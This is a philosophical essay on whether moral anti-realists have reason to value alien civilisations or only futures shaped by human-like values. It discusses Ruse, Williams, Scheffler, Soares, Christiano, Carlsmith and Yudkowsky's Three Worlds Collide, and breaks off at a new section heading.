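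Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that if humans had grown up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Michael Ruse extended this idea to other planets in his 1985 essay "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?" He and the biologist E. O. Wilson wanted to base moral philosophy on facts about how humans evolved, and in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* they complain that philosophers treat ethical premises like mathematical ones, as eternal truths independent of human evolution. In *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* (2009), Ruse takes as his motto their earlier claim that ethics is an illusion natural selection gave us to make us cooperate.

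Robert Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, reports that Ruse and Wilson think an alien race could have a radically different moral system. Richards agrees that our moral system is the product of an evolved capacity, but argues that a radically different one is impossible. If he is right, anti-realists can also expect moral agreement between species, because evolution could produce it without any independent moral truths. We have evidence from only one planet, so I would not put much confidence in either prediction.

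Even if aliens shared our moral system exactly, they might not care about us. Two species could each live by the rule "protect your own kind" and so share a moral system without caring about each other. Conversely, a human can value the welfare of a species whose morality she finds repellent.

Ruse's title also raises two separate questions. If Harman is right, it might be odd to say that an Andromedan who had no reason to refrain from a violent act was wrong to commit it. But it could still be terrible that the act took place. By human standards, that would depend on what the act did to the victim, which we can't infer just because Andromedans permit it.

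### Is concern for the far future mere caprice?

Critics have posed a dilemma for people who want the universe to be flourishing billions of years from now. If value is something that intelligent beings discover, like mathematics, then aliens are as likely to discover it as we are. If value is arbitrary, then concern for the far future has no philosophical justification and is just a whim of people who happen to enjoy imagining a universe full of life.

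Calling a value "arbitrary" can mean that it is contingent or that it is a caprice. A value is contingent if we could have lacked it under a different history. A caprice is a wish that has little connection with the rest of what a person wants, and that she would probably drop if she thought about it. A father's love for his daughter is contingent, since he might never have met her mother, but it is not a caprice, because it shapes much of his life and survives reflection. Concern for distant creatures can also be contingent without being a caprice. Someone who hates suffering, and who sees no reason why its time or place should make it less bad, comes to care about the far future by extending a value she already holds.

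The objection also proves too much. If contingency removed the justification for caring about the year one billion, it would remove the justification for caring about patients in hospital next week, because the anti-realist thinks both concerns depend on attitudes we might not have had. A critic who rejects only the first concern needs a reason other than contingency to treat distant lives differently.

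The critics make a better point when they say that even purely human descendants might abandon anything like our present values over billions of years. This counts against assuming that a galaxy will be good by our standard merely because our descendants live in it. It isn't an argument against caring what happens, since we can judge our descendants' future by that standard, just as we can judge the aliens' future.

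They are also right that the anti-realist has no justification that must move every listener. She can justify her concern to people who share enough of her values, but she may have nothing persuasive to say to anyone else. Williams thinks we can still have reason to encourage unselfish dispositions in others, because we have such dispositions ourselves.

### What anti-realism leaves open

Except in its Kantian versions, anti-realism permits concern for aliens but does not require it. Two people's idealised values can differ, so one might care about alien joy while the other cares only about futures shaped by human-like values, and neither need be mistaken. How much to care depends on a person's other values and on what the aliens are like. The person who cares about alien joy can try to change the other's mind by describing the aliens' lives in as much detail as possible.

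## What does a cosmopolitan value in an alien civilisation?

Which details of the aliens' lives will win someone over depends on what she values in them, and cosmopolitans can disagree about that. Four candidates come up most often:

- felt welfare, meaning how good or bad the aliens' lives feel to them
- satisfied preferences, meaning that the aliens get what they want, whether or not they feel anything when they get it
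- culture, meaning the diversity of alien societies and what they achieve in art, science and so on
- fairness, meaning that the aliens have their share of the universe, whatever they do with it

These tend to go together in humans, since people who get what they want are usually pleased. Aliens might have some without the others. Imagine three species that could settle the empty galaxy. The Clockmakers build cities and write long histories but feel nothing. The Stackers are contented creatures who want only to cover planets with identical concrete cubes. The Masters have a brilliant culture and keep slaves, whose pain they enjoy.

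| | Clockmakers | Stackers | Masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt welfare | No value | Good, because they are contented | Good for the Masters and terrible for the slaves |
| Satisfied preferences | Good, if a creature without feelings can want things | As good as any other species' success | The Masters' success counts in favour, the slaves' frustration against |
| Culture | Possibly very good | Very little after the first few cubes | Possibly very good, whatever it cost the slaves |
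| Fairness | They have a claim only if creatures without feelings can have claims | They have a full claim | Masters and slaves both have claims |

Someone who cares only about felt welfare won't mind that the Stackers' ambition is dull, but she may regret that they turned matter into concrete when it could have supported more contented creatures. Someone who cares about satisfied preferences sees every cube as a success. But the Masters are a problem for her, because if a million of them enjoy each slave's pain, their satisfied preferences might outweigh the slave's frustrated ones. She can refuse to count preferences for other creatures to suffer, but then she needs some further value to explain why those preferences don't count.

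The value of culture and fairness also depends on who else exists. The AI researcher Nate Soares suspects that much of an alien civilisation's value might come from its interaction with ours, and from the fairness of its having a just fraction of the universe. If humanity dies out and aliens take the galaxies we would have settled, they will have no humans to interact with or share the universe with. A cosmopolitan who values aliens mainly as company should therefore take little comfort from their replacing us, whereas one who values their happiness would consider it just as valuable in our absence.

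Even Soares, who thinks fairness may turn out to be one of the main things humans value for its own sake, puts a limit on it. If humans held three times as many stars as an alien neighbour, they could equalise the holdings by giving away a third of theirs. Soares thinks they probably shouldn't, because in most cases the gift would sacrifice too much of the other things cosmopolitans care about.

### Creatures that feel nothing

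The Clockmakers may sound impossible, since every creature we know of that can build a city also has feelings. Soares offers a thought experiment that makes it easier to imagine such ability without feelings. A time machine performs a random sequence of actions, then checks whether a specified outcome has occurred. If it hasn't, the machine resets time and tries another sequence. An observer would see only the successful attempt, in which the machine appeared to steer skilfully around every obstacle, though it never planned or learned anything.

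Nobody could build this machine, and an evolved species would have to achieve its goals some other way. The example shows at most that reliably producing an outcome doesn't logically require experience. Soares goes further and guesses that the odds are two or three to one against many advanced alien species being sentient. He also allows a one-in-four chance that his picture of consciousness contains a huge mistake. He doesn't set out the theory behind these odds, so they are weak evidence.

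He sorts aliens by whether they are sentient and by whether they turn galaxies into something we would find wonderful, however strange, or something we would find worthless, such as endless copies of a tiny molecular squiggle. He calls those that make something wonderful "brethren". He guesses that non-sentient brethren are the most common type, followed by non-sentient squiggle-makers, then sentient brethren, and finally sentient squiggle-makers.

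Aliens that feel nothing are the hardest to value. Soares finds it plausible that a universe in which humans trade with unfeeling crystal formations would be better than one with no aliens, even though humans would control less of it. The crystals might have a complicated history and make fascinating conversation partners. But Soares also warns that people see minds far too readily, even in stick figures. That warning applies to his own example, because it is difficult to picture a fascinating conversation without picturing a conscious partner. Elsewhere he compares a world without sentience to an empty art gallery, and thinks it matters greatly whether someone is there to enjoy the art.

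A cosmopolitan can test whether she values culture for its own sake by asking if a galaxy that the Clockmakers fill with symphonies nobody anywhere ever hears would be better than an empty one. If she thinks it wouldn't, she probably liked the crystals because of what humans would get from knowing them.

### The symmetry argument

Maxime Riché, who has written about how alien civilisations affect longtermist priorities, has a short argument for valuing more of what aliens care about than most cosmopolitans do. He addresses it to impartial people who want the far future to go well. If moral realism is true, he thinks, such people should look for the best values. If it is false, their values should be roughly symmetrical between humans and aliens:

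1. A person values certain things only because humans value them.
2. An impartial person treats human and alien valuers alike.
3. So if she is impartial, she should also value things that aliens value, only because aliens value them.

A woman who has no interest in chess might want it to survive because so many people love it. If she is impartial in Riché's sense, she should want an alien game to survive for the same reason, even if she would find it unbearable to watch, and she should also want the Stackers to have their cubes.

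The argument's scope depends on how many of our values are like her concern for chess. Hatred of suffering usually isn't, because even though it comes from humans, it is concern for whoever is suffering. A woman who hates suffering doesn't value its absence "only because humans value it", so Riché's argument gives her no reason to balance that hatred against the Masters' love of suffering.

The argument also needs impartiality, which doesn't follow from anti-realism. If anti-realism is true, we can't favour human attitudes on the grounds that they are closer to the moral truth, but nor does every valuer have an objective claim to be taken into account. A mother can accept that her son is not objectively more important than other children and still love him most. Soares imagines finding a pile of sand on some planet that happens to spell out a complete system of values in Morse code. Nobody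 would feel obliged to compromise with the sand. An alien is very different because it may suffer or have hopes, but those differences move us only because we already care about suffering and hope.

People can also be impartial in different ways. Baum and colleagues' universalist is impartial about where valuable things are found, while Riché's impartial person is impartial about whose valuing counts. A universalist who cares about knowledge gives the Clockmakers' science the same weight as ours, but she has no reason to care about the cubes. Riché's kind of impartiality seems to require caring about the cubes at least a little.

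Anyone who accepts his version must then add up the values of different species, even though gambles can't show whether a cube matters more to a Stacker than chess does to a human. They could give one vote to every species, every individual, or perhaps every galaxy. If a million alien species exist and each species gets one vote, things that only humans care about get about a millionth of the total weight. If each individual gets a vote, the species that breed fastest have the most influence. Humans would be choosing between these rules, and that choice is a value judgement too.

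The argument works best against someone who claims to be impartial but wants to preserve human traditions merely because humans cherish them. She must either want to preserve the traditions aliens cherish too or stop calling herself impartial. If she is an anti-realist, she can give up the claim to impartiality without making a factual mistake.

### Tolerance without limits

Rob Bensinger, who helped Soares write about these questions, points out that someone who fully embraced every difference in values would seem to have no preferences left, since she would accept anything. So although cosmopolitans tend to admire tolerance, the best cosmopolitan probably wouldn't welcome every set of values equally.

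We can see how this happens by supposing that she gives equal weight to every system of values that any mind could possibly have. For each possible mind that assigns a future the value v, another possible mind has exactly the opposite tastes and assigns it −v. Each pair adds up to

v + (−v) = 0,

so pairing them off this way gives every future, from the best to the most horrible, a total of zero. She can't even prefer a tolerant universe to an intolerant one.

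She might restrict herself to minds that will actually exist. The values then no longer cancel, but she has nothing to say about which minds should exist. By her standard, a galaxy full of squiggle-makers who get exactly what they want is as good as a galaxy full of happy, curious creatures who do. A species that wipes out its rivals before they can develop will also leave fewer frustrated wishes in the universe.

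Soares replies that cosmopolitanism is a particular human value, or group of values, that favours some futures over others, not an average of everybody's preferences. He thinks a good cosmopolitan should be happier to hear that a friendly, sentient species will build an amazing civilisation in a galaxy than that something will turn the galaxy into paperclips.

Soares imagines ant-people who would gladly kill us and lay eggs in our corpses, and who trade with us only because we are too well defended. He would like them anyway and wish them well, because his goodwill doesn't depend on theirs. But suppose the ant-people are about to annihilate the Fuzzies, who live on a planet in ant-people territory and haven't yet developed advanced technology. A person of unlimited tolerance would have to balance the Fuzzies' wish to live against the ant-people's wish to kill them. Soares would protect the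 Fuzzies, preferably by offering the ant-people something in exchange. He would still care about the ant-people's welfare, but he wouldn't give up any of his compassion for the Fuzzies to meet the ant-people halfway.

The Blight is a stretch of the universe that looks a bit like life but clearly isn't sentient. Soares would keep some of it in museums and clean up the rest. He is less tolerant of the Blight than of the crystals, although neither feels anything, so he must think the crystals' culture has some value that the Blight lacks. Someone who cared only about felt welfare would see no difference in final value between them, and might clear away both to make room for creatures that can enjoy themselves.

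An alien could object that this is just favouritism for human values. Soares accepts that the values are human but denies that this makes them narrow. He compares his liking for vanilla ice cream with his wish for everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and for alien minds to have whatever alien satisfactions they long for. Both attitudes are his, and other minds may lack either. He therefore warns that intelligence doesn't guarantee cosmopolitan values. He thinks people who expect any sufficiently intelligent species to be broad-minded are assuming that it will share a specific value that happens to seem natural to them.

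It is hard to say how often evolution produces that value. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, has discussed about ten accidents that might explain human kindness, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their habit of using empathy to predict one another. No other species is likely to have the same history, but Christiano argues that if ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, then kindness has many possible causes, and other species probably have some of their own. His argument makes it hard to be confident that kind aliens are extremely rare, but it can't show that they are common, because humans are our only example.

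### Babyeaters and Superhappies

In *Three Worlds Collide* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a human ship meets two alien species. The novella is a good test of respect for alien preferences because its aliens are intelligent and sincere but hold values that most humans would find appalling.

In the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the crew discover that one species, which they call the Babyeaters, eats nearly all its own young. A parent may have a hundred children, of whom only one can survive. The children have full-sized brains and can talk, and they protest and scream while the adults eat them. Their parents love them, and regard overcoming this love as a holy sacrifice. The Babyeaters now have the technology to prevent the extra births, but choose not to use it.

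The ship's psychologist thinks this began because early Babyeaters kept the whole tribe's young in shared pens and couldn't feed them all. Each parent gained by adding more children, but more children survived in total if the adults culled them, so the tribe punished anyone who hid a child or showed mercy. She thinks honour and friendship later developed from the emotions that enforced this rule. The Babyeaters' word for "good" literally means "to eat children".

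Someone who values only culture might rate the Babyeaters highly, because they have literature and a taboo against war. The taboo began after they adopted the scientific method and its supporters killed everyone who rejected it. Someone who values felt welfare will be horrified, because 99 terrified children may die for every one who grows up.

Adult Babyeaters want the children eaten, but the children, who far outnumber them, do not. Respecting alien preferences therefore doesn't necessarily require leaving the Babyeaters alone. A species has no preferences apart from those of its members, so a cosmopolitan has to decide whose preferences to respect, and whether to go by their present preferences or idealised ones. A Babyeater child who lived long enough to absorb its people's morality might come to approve of the custom that would have killed it. If she relies on what the child would eventually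 think, she may end up disregarding its present wish not to be eaten.

Even a cosmopolitan who is sure that the adult Babyeaters' values are terrible has a reason to be careful about changing them. When one of the crew asks whether they could persuade the Babyeaters that they are wrong, the psychologist warns that success might be worse than failure. The Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness and write "wrong" with the same symbol as "mercy", so the psychologist expects that they would hunt themselves to extinction if they came to believe they had committed such a crime.

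The Superhappies, who are much more powerful than humanity, then put humans in a similar position. They want to end suffering by altering human minds. Most of the crew's reasons for interfering with the Babyeaters also support the Superhappies' plan, since human children also suffer without having agreed to it. A reader who would rescue the Babyeaters' children needs a stronger objection to the Superhappies than that humans like their own way of life. She could say that human children mostly want to keep the minds they have, whereas the Babyeaters' children are begging for rescue. That is a real difference, but it depends on what the children want, and a cosmopolitan who cares only about felt welfare may not think it matters.

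Yudkowsky gave *Three Worlds Collide* a "Normal Ending", in which the Superhappies alter humanity, and a "True Ending", in which humans destroy an inhabited star system to prevent it. According to *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on the fan wiki All The Tropes, preferring the Normal Ending is one of the most common reactions to the story. This is a wiki's impression rather than a survey result, but it suggests that humans disagree about whether they would want to keep their pain, and more reflection might not resolve the disagreement.

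*Three Worlds Collide* isn't evidence of how common cruel aliens are. Yudkowsky says he wrote the story partly to illustrate some points about naturalistic metaethics, which tries to explain morality without anything outside the natural world, and he designed its aliens accordingly.

### Respecting aliens and sharing their goals

A person can respect the wishes of creatures she meets without wanting the universe to be full of whatever they like. Christiano and Soares discussed something close to this distinction in an exchange that began over whether a powerful AI would spare humanity. They tested their views partly by considering how humans would treat weaker aliens.

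Christiano thinks humans care a little about what weaker creatures want. If we only enjoyed having cows around, we could replace them with something more attractive and cow-shaped, but he thinks we also care slightly about whether the actual cows get what they want. He estimates that humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of whatever weak creatures happened to exist.

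Soares doubts that human kindness consists of this. He might spend $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. He guesses that if humans met a young alien species, they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply grant its wishes or leave it alone. He also thinks "giving creatures what they want" is too vague to guide us much. For instance, it isn't clear whether giving a baby what it wants would include letting it grow up. Creatures who gained power before wisdom might approve of every step towards a life they would have rejected at the start.

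Christiano answers that if kind people found that their help horrified its recipients, they would try to help in some other way. In practice, respecting someone's preferences largely means letting them run their own affairs, which we can do without working out their idealised values. Another participant adds that anyone afraid of ruining the aliens could leave them alone.

Christiano's reply seems right about aliens who can say no, but Soares has the stronger case when they can't, or when they would say yes to something disastrous. His fish example also shows how easily a cosmopolitan can go from valuing what creatures want to valuing what she would like them to become.

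Others in the discussion asked why creatures who already exist should get special treatment. One expected that, after enough reflection, he would no longer favour them over creatures who could exist instead. Christiano thinks this impartiality is typical of utilitarians and rare among everybody else. Another commenter loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but didn't think adding chickens would improve a perfect world.

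A person can feel about the Stackers the way this commenter feels about chickens. She wants them to have good lives and some planets to cover with cubes, and she would be ashamed to take their home from them, but she sees no reason to fill an empty galaxy with Stackers or concrete. Her respect could still do them a lot of good, since even a millionth of the 20 billion galaxies that Moorhouse and MacAskill think humans could reach is 20,000 galaxies.

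If the Stackers already exist and want the empty galaxy, she has some reason to let them have it, as she would with anybody's harmless ambition. Other uses could easily outweigh that reason. But if humanity had died out and nobody else wanted the galaxy, she could be mildly pleased that the Stackers got it.

### Could we make our own aliens?

If alien company is valuable, humans who controlled the galaxy could create aliens themselves. They could design minds with unfamiliar senses and desires, or seed a thousand planets with microbes and let them evolve. This would probably produce more variety than a single alien species would, and humans could try to avoid creating anyone like the Masters. Soares himself hopes that our descendants will build new kinds of minds and befriend them.

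This is a strong objection to anyone who would give up a galaxy to aliens for the sake of diversity or happiness, because humans could use the same galaxy to produce both. It is a weaker objection to someone who values meeting minds independent of us. Soares thinks humans would be enriched by meeting minds that are "not of our own creation". A designed species might surprise its designers, but it would owe its existence and perhaps its character to human choices. The species that evolved on the seeded planets would be more independent, though humans would still have picked the planets and the microbes.

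Made-to-order aliens also can't substitute for real ones when it comes to fairness or respect. If the Stackers exist, they have wishes and perhaps a claim to some of the stars, and creating a more interesting species elsewhere wouldn't satisfy that claim.

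## What is the case for valuing only futures shaped by human-like values?

People who think that only human-like futures are worth having can mean at least three things:

- only human lives matter (the species claim)
- only what human-like values would choose matters, whoever carries it out (the values claim)
- only what I would endorse matters (the endorsement claim)

An alien species could evolve to care about much the same things as we do. Its members might love their young, tease their friends, mourn their dead and argue about music. A galaxy run by these aliens could have value under the values claim, but not under the species claim. The reverse is true of a galaxy run by descendants of ours who cared only about concrete cubes. Under the endorsement claim, a galaxy's value depends on who is judging it. A devout woman might find the aliens' galaxy worthless because nobody in it prays,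 and think the same of a galaxy run by human atheists.

The parochial stance is closest to the values claim. But the best-known arguments for favouring humanity concern the species.

### Loyalty to the species

Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* argues against Peter Singer and other critics of "speciesism", who think that favouring humans merely because they are human is a prejudice like racism. Williams agrees with the anti-realist that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans, or anything else, could be important. He thinks that people who favour humans need only claim that humans are more important to us, and that his critics are mistaken to suppose they must claim that humans are more important, full stop.

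The critics also say that "it's a human being" isn't a good enough reason for special treatment. Williams replies that we use it as one all the time. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking what they are like. Singer would replace species membership with properties such as self-awareness and rationality, and Williams asks why those should count when being human doesn't. If they count because we esteem them, being human can count too, because we also care about human beings. If they count because the world is better for containing self-aware creatures, the critic has brought back the cosmic point of view.

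This argument puts the two sides on an equal footing, but it doesn't show that Williams's side is right. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams but accepts that a person might value sentience and rationality without valuing humanity as such. Williams could tell such a person only that her values have no firmer foundation than his, which a cosmopolitan anti-realist already believes.

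Williams's second argument is against the impartial observer whom many utilitarians use as a model. This observer takes on the suffering of every creature equally. Williams thinks that doing so for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone really guided by it would annihilate the planet. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu object that the observer would take in happiness as well as suffering. Grau answers that the happiness would be little consolation to someone in such torment, and compares the case to Ivan Karamazov's question about whether we would agree to create a happy world if it required torturing one child to death. Grau may be right about what a person could bear, but a cosmopolitan can compare two galaxies without feeling all the pain in them, just as a doctor can decide which patient is sicker without feeling their fevers.

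### Williams's benevolent aliens

At the end of *The Human Prejudice*, Williams imagines visitors very different from Harman's. They are benevolent, reasonable, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They plan to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects that humans would split into collaborators and resisters, and that the resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species. He thinks we would all understand this appeal, since we act on the same loyalty whenever we give someone special consideration for being human.

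Williams then supposes the aliens conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. The collaborators have agreed to judge by principles they share with the aliens, so if they hesitate now, they can't be sure their reluctance isn't one more self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

Singer replied in 2009, in a passage Grau quotes, that the right answer is "I'm on the side that does what is right". He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could conclude that removing us was necessary to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if it were necessary, he thinks we should reject the instinct to side with our species, as we should any other tribal instinct.

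An anti-realist can use "what is right" to mean what her own idealised values favour. Singer's answer then suits someone who, after reflection, cares more about preventing misery than about humanity, but not someone whose loyalty to humanity survives reflection.

The resister can also accept the aliens' forecast that there would be less misery without us, and even agree that the result would be better overall, and still fight. Loyalty explains why she fights, but it doesn't imply that the aliens' future would be worthless.

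Savulescu also objects that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends on genes or on who can breed with whom. He expects that we wouldn't much mind discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon. Grau agrees, but thinks this is because "human" in moral contexts means an everyday kind to which we belong, not a biological species, and our silicon neighbours would clearly belong to it too. This answers the objection to Williams but weakens the species claim. If silicon neighbours can be human in the sense that matters, perhaps the Cousins could be too, at least after living among us for a few centuries.

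### Attachment to humanity

Williams's resister takes humanity's side in a conflict, but people also want humanity to continue when nobody is attacking it. Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, attributes this to our existing attachments. He thinks some of our strongest reasons to care about the future come from a conservative disposition to preserve the things we value, not from a duty to promote the good.

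*The Significance of Future Generations* (Altshuler, 2020) describes the thought experiment behind this view, in which humanity dies out soon after our own deaths. Nobody we know dies any earlier than they otherwise would, yet many of our activities seem to lose their point. A woman working on a cure that will take eighty years to develop might see no reason to continue her work.

In a review of Scheffler's book, the philosopher Hilary Greaves lists four kinds of reason Scheffler gives for caring about future generations. Reasons of interest arise because the value of many of our activities depends on humanity surviving long after us. The other three are reasons of love, valuation and reciprocity.

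Aliens could satisfy some of these reasons. An astronomer who wants somebody to finish her map of the galaxy could leave her charts to the Clockmakers. The medical researcher would probably be disappointed, because alien bodies are unlikely to need her cure. Aliens are least able to satisfy reasons of love. If humanity went extinct, news of the Clockmakers wouldn't console someone who loved it, just as hearing that the family next door is thriving doesn't console a mother who has lost her son.

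Scheffler thinks that what matters to us is that the causal and temporal chain of generations continues. Crocker (2021) doubts this and argues that we would care about the future for the reasons Scheffler gives even if our causal connection to it were very unfamiliar. Suppose that humanity dies out, and a million years later the Cousins find frozen human embryos and raise them. The ordinary chain has broken, but most people who love humanity would probably be delighted. If the Cousins found only our libraries, and took up our music and unsolved mathematical problems, there would still be something to be pleased about, though less than if they had raised the embryos.

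The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a similar conservatism in his essay "Rescuing Conservatism". He thought we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something somewhat more valuable, because we value that particular thing and not just the amount of value in it. On this view, humanity could be worth keeping even if aliens would make slightly better use of its galaxies.

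But Cohen's reasoning applies to any valuable thing that exists. If the Cousins already have a civilisation, a follower of Cohen should object to replacing it with a slightly better human one. His view also gives little guidance about an empty galaxy, because neither the human nor the alien cities that might be built there exist yet. If humanity were already secure somewhere else, it could give up the galaxy without losing anything that now exists. Attachment therefore gives us a strong reason to want humanity to survive, but a much weaker reason to want it to spread everywhere.

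In his chapter *Attachment and Axiology*, Scheffler contrasts his approach with attempts to rank whole states of affairs by their value. A person can therefore share all of Scheffler's attachments and still think a galaxy full of Cousins would be just as good as one full of humans.

### Does it matter who did the choosing?

The values claim gives no weight to ancestry. An anti-realist might argue for it like this:

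1. No future is good independently of what anyone values.
2. When humans call a future good, they are judging it by human values.
3. So a future is good, by this standard, to the extent that it contains what human values would choose.
4. Aliens with different goals aren't aiming at those things, so they could produce them only by luck.
5. So only futures shaped by human-like values are good.

The argument fails at the last step, because aliens without human-like values might still happen to create things that humans value. Suppose a galaxy is home to the Gardeners, whose rulers care only about covering planets with a certain moss. The moss grows best when its keepers are happy, so the rulers have arranged for billions of keepers to have good friends and plenty of time to sing. If human values favour happiness and friendship wherever they occur, this galaxy contains a great deal that is good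 by those values.

Such luck might be extremely rare, but how much value is lost when goals differ is a separate issue. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, writes that any future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals" will contain almost nothing of worth. This is a prediction about what other goal systems would produce, so a person could accept it and still be glad to hear that the moss-keepers are happy.

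The parochial stance requires the further claim that being guided by human-like values matters in itself. This claim has some merit, because some things we value depend on the motives behind them. A thank-you letter produced by a printer fault isn't worth much, and a man who only pretended to like us was never our friend. So if the moss-keepers acted like friends for wholly alien reasons, their galaxy might contain no friendship.

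That argument requires the keepers to have the right motives, but their rulers could still care only about moss. It also doesn't apply to all goods. Suppose a jailer treats a prisoner's toothache only because he wants a promotion. His motive doesn't make the prisoner's relief any less valuable. Anyone who thinks an alien's relief is worthless because the wrong values caused it needs to explain why the prisoner's relief is different.

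### No standard but one's own

The values claim also leaves open whose human-like values to use, since two people may still disagree after reflection. The argument for the endorsement claim starts from this problem. If nothing is objectively valuable, no fact makes the average human's values more authoritative for a person than her own, so she can appeal only to what she herself would endorse. Even if she defers to humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, she does so because she endorses deferring to it.

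This seems to explain correctly where her judgements come from. But the principle "only what I would endorse matters" then doesn't exclude anything in particular, since a cosmopolitan who endorses alien joy can accept the principle and still hold that alien joy matters.

The endorsement claim is parochial if it means that a galaxy is worthless unless someone who shares the anti-realist's values controls it. The absence of an objective standard doesn't support that, because a standard that is hers alone can still be about other creatures. She needs a further premise, such as that anyone whose values differed even slightly from hers would make a galaxy worthless by her standard.

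### If difference removes value, where do we stop?

That premise would also count against many humans. In *An even deeper atheism*, an essay mainly about artificial intelligence, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that two sets of values can agree about everyday cases but favour completely different futures when someone with enormous power pursues either to the limit. If this is a reason not to trust aliens with a galaxy, it may also be a reason not to trust other humans with one.

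Yudkowsky thinks that a future could lose all its value if it lacked novelty or contact with reality. Carlsmith has friends who would be content to repeat the same perfect experience forever, or to live inside a machine that simulates whatever they enjoy. If they still thought so after reflection, by Yudkowsky's standard they would be no better as rulers of the universe than someone who wanted to fill it with paperclips.

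Carlsmith's next example is a dispute between utilitarians. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, whereas negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. They have a great deal in common, but with unlimited power the first group would fill a galaxy with bliss and the second would prefer an empty one. The classical utilitarians might then disagree about which kind of pleasure is best. Eventually a person might trust nobody but herself, and perhaps not even her future self, since a book or a bout of indigestion could slightly alter her values.

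Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and he thinks a great many humans would create a much better future than a paperclip maximizer would. He wants to show that some common assumptions lead people towards the view unless they add something that blocks the conclusion.

A parochialist who says that alien futures lack value because aliens differ from us must explain why she draws the line at her species and not at her culture or herself, since humans differ from one another too. Carlsmith also notes that even someone who trusted only herself with power might care about someone else "as a patient", meaning as a being whose welfare counts. For example, a person could want the Stackers to be happy while refusing to give them any power.

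The parochialist might reply that humans have similar brains and bodies, so their values would end up close together after enough reflection. Readers of Carlsmith's essay debated this in a thread headed *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*. One quotes Yudkowsky's remark that even a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with us if, fully informed, he would take a pill to stop being one. Another takes Yudkowsky to mean that human values would end up in a small region of possible goals. Several others doubt that humans would converge, and Carlsmith calls strong convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Even if humans did converge, that would justify drawing the line around creatures with similar values, which would include the Cousins.

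**Shared history.** Human societies have traded, fought and learned from one another for thousands of years, and no alien has taken part. This gives the parochialist a reason other than similarity to draw the line at our species, and it excludes the Cousins. But shared history explains why we feel close to people better than it explains why their happiness has value. When two human populations met after ten thousand years apart, the happiness of each had already mattered before they met.

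**Caring about what others want.** One reader in the same thread suggests that a person's values can include other people getting what they want. If Alice wants Bob to have the life he would choose, she will still care about his values however far she pursues her own. This could stop the slide between people who care about each other. But Alice could want the same for an alien, and then she would no longer be a parochialist.

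Another reader imagines a world where everyone wants plenty of food for themselves and nobody minds if others starve. By Carlsmith's test, they are all as bad as paperclip-makers to one another, yet they could all support a plan to feed everyone. They need the plan to include their values, but they don't need to control it. A third reader wouldn't trust even his present self with unlimited power, and doesn't know how to reflect well except among equals. If he is right, a person can't safely trust only herself, because she needs other people to help her work out what she values.

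The parochialist's most plausible reply is that a future's value declines gradually as the values shaping it become less like her own. She might give 0.9 to a galaxy run by people from her own culture, 0.7 to one run by typical humans or by the Cousins, and 0.05 to one run by the Stackers. She then doesn't have to justify a sharp line at the edge of her culture or her species. But because she gives the Stackers' galaxy some value, she can no longer say that *only* human-like futures count.

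She could restore the "only" by giving no value to any galaxy that would score below 0.1. The cut-off might be vague, but so is the line between a hill and a mountain. The more serious problem is that ranking by similarity of values won't put every human above every alien. A human dictator who loves torture would probably score lower than the Cousins, and perhaps lower than the Stackers.

### Less value or closer ties?

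Suppose a mother can rescue either her son or two of her neighbour's children from a fire, and she rescues her son. She has a special tie to him and may think she owes him more, so we wouldn't conclude that she thinks each of the other children is worth less than half as much as he is.

A preference for human futures might express a judgement that alien flourishing has no value, which is the parochial stance. But it might instead come from love for humanity, or from a belief that we owe more to our own. These motives are compatible with alien flourishing being as good as ours. Grau reports that the philosopher Jeff McMahan allows a small amount of partiality towards humans based on special relations.

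Choices between gambles can't separate these two possibilities. The mother might give up the certainty of saving a stranger's child for a chance of saving her son, but only if that chance were above 10%. By the method described earlier, the stranger's child would have a value of 0.1. Most mothers would be appalled by that description of their choice. Somebody who values an alien galaxy at 0.1 might likewise be expressing how much she loves humanity.

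An anti-realist can draw this distinction even though she thinks all value depends on attitudes, because she can have different attitudes to different questions. She can ask how she would feel on learning of a flourishing alien galaxy so far away that no human could ever have reached it. If the news would please her, she values alien flourishing, and her preference for human galaxies must come at least partly from her ties. If she would feel nothing, even after learning everything about the aliens' lives, her stance is probably parochial.

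A woman loyal to humanity can also ask what she would want from a rescuer with no ties to either side. The mother may beg the firefighters to save her son first, but she can understand why they would save the two other children first. Similarly, the woman loyal to humanity might admit that an impartial Clockmaker should save two planets of Cousins before one planet of humans. Someone who gave the Cousins no value would have no reason to admit this.

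Williams's argument fits the view based on ties much better than it fits the parochial stance. He says humans are more important *to us*, and he regards compassion for other animals as part of a humane outlook. Grau adds that caring about humanity as such is compatible with giving some non-humans an equal or higher moral status. Scheffler's reasons depend on attachment, and Cohen is concerned with valuable things that already exist. People who value alien flourishing can also be loyal to humanity and want it to last, so these attitudes alone don't support giving alien flourishing no value at all.

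Ties also have limits. The mother may save her son before two other children, but she may not burn down their school to give him a bigger garden. Loyalty to humanity might justify resisting Williams's aliens, and perhaps hurrying to settle the empty galaxy before the Cousins get there. Taking a galaxy where the Cousins already live would be much harder to justify.

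## How much value is lost when a civilisation's goals differ from ours?

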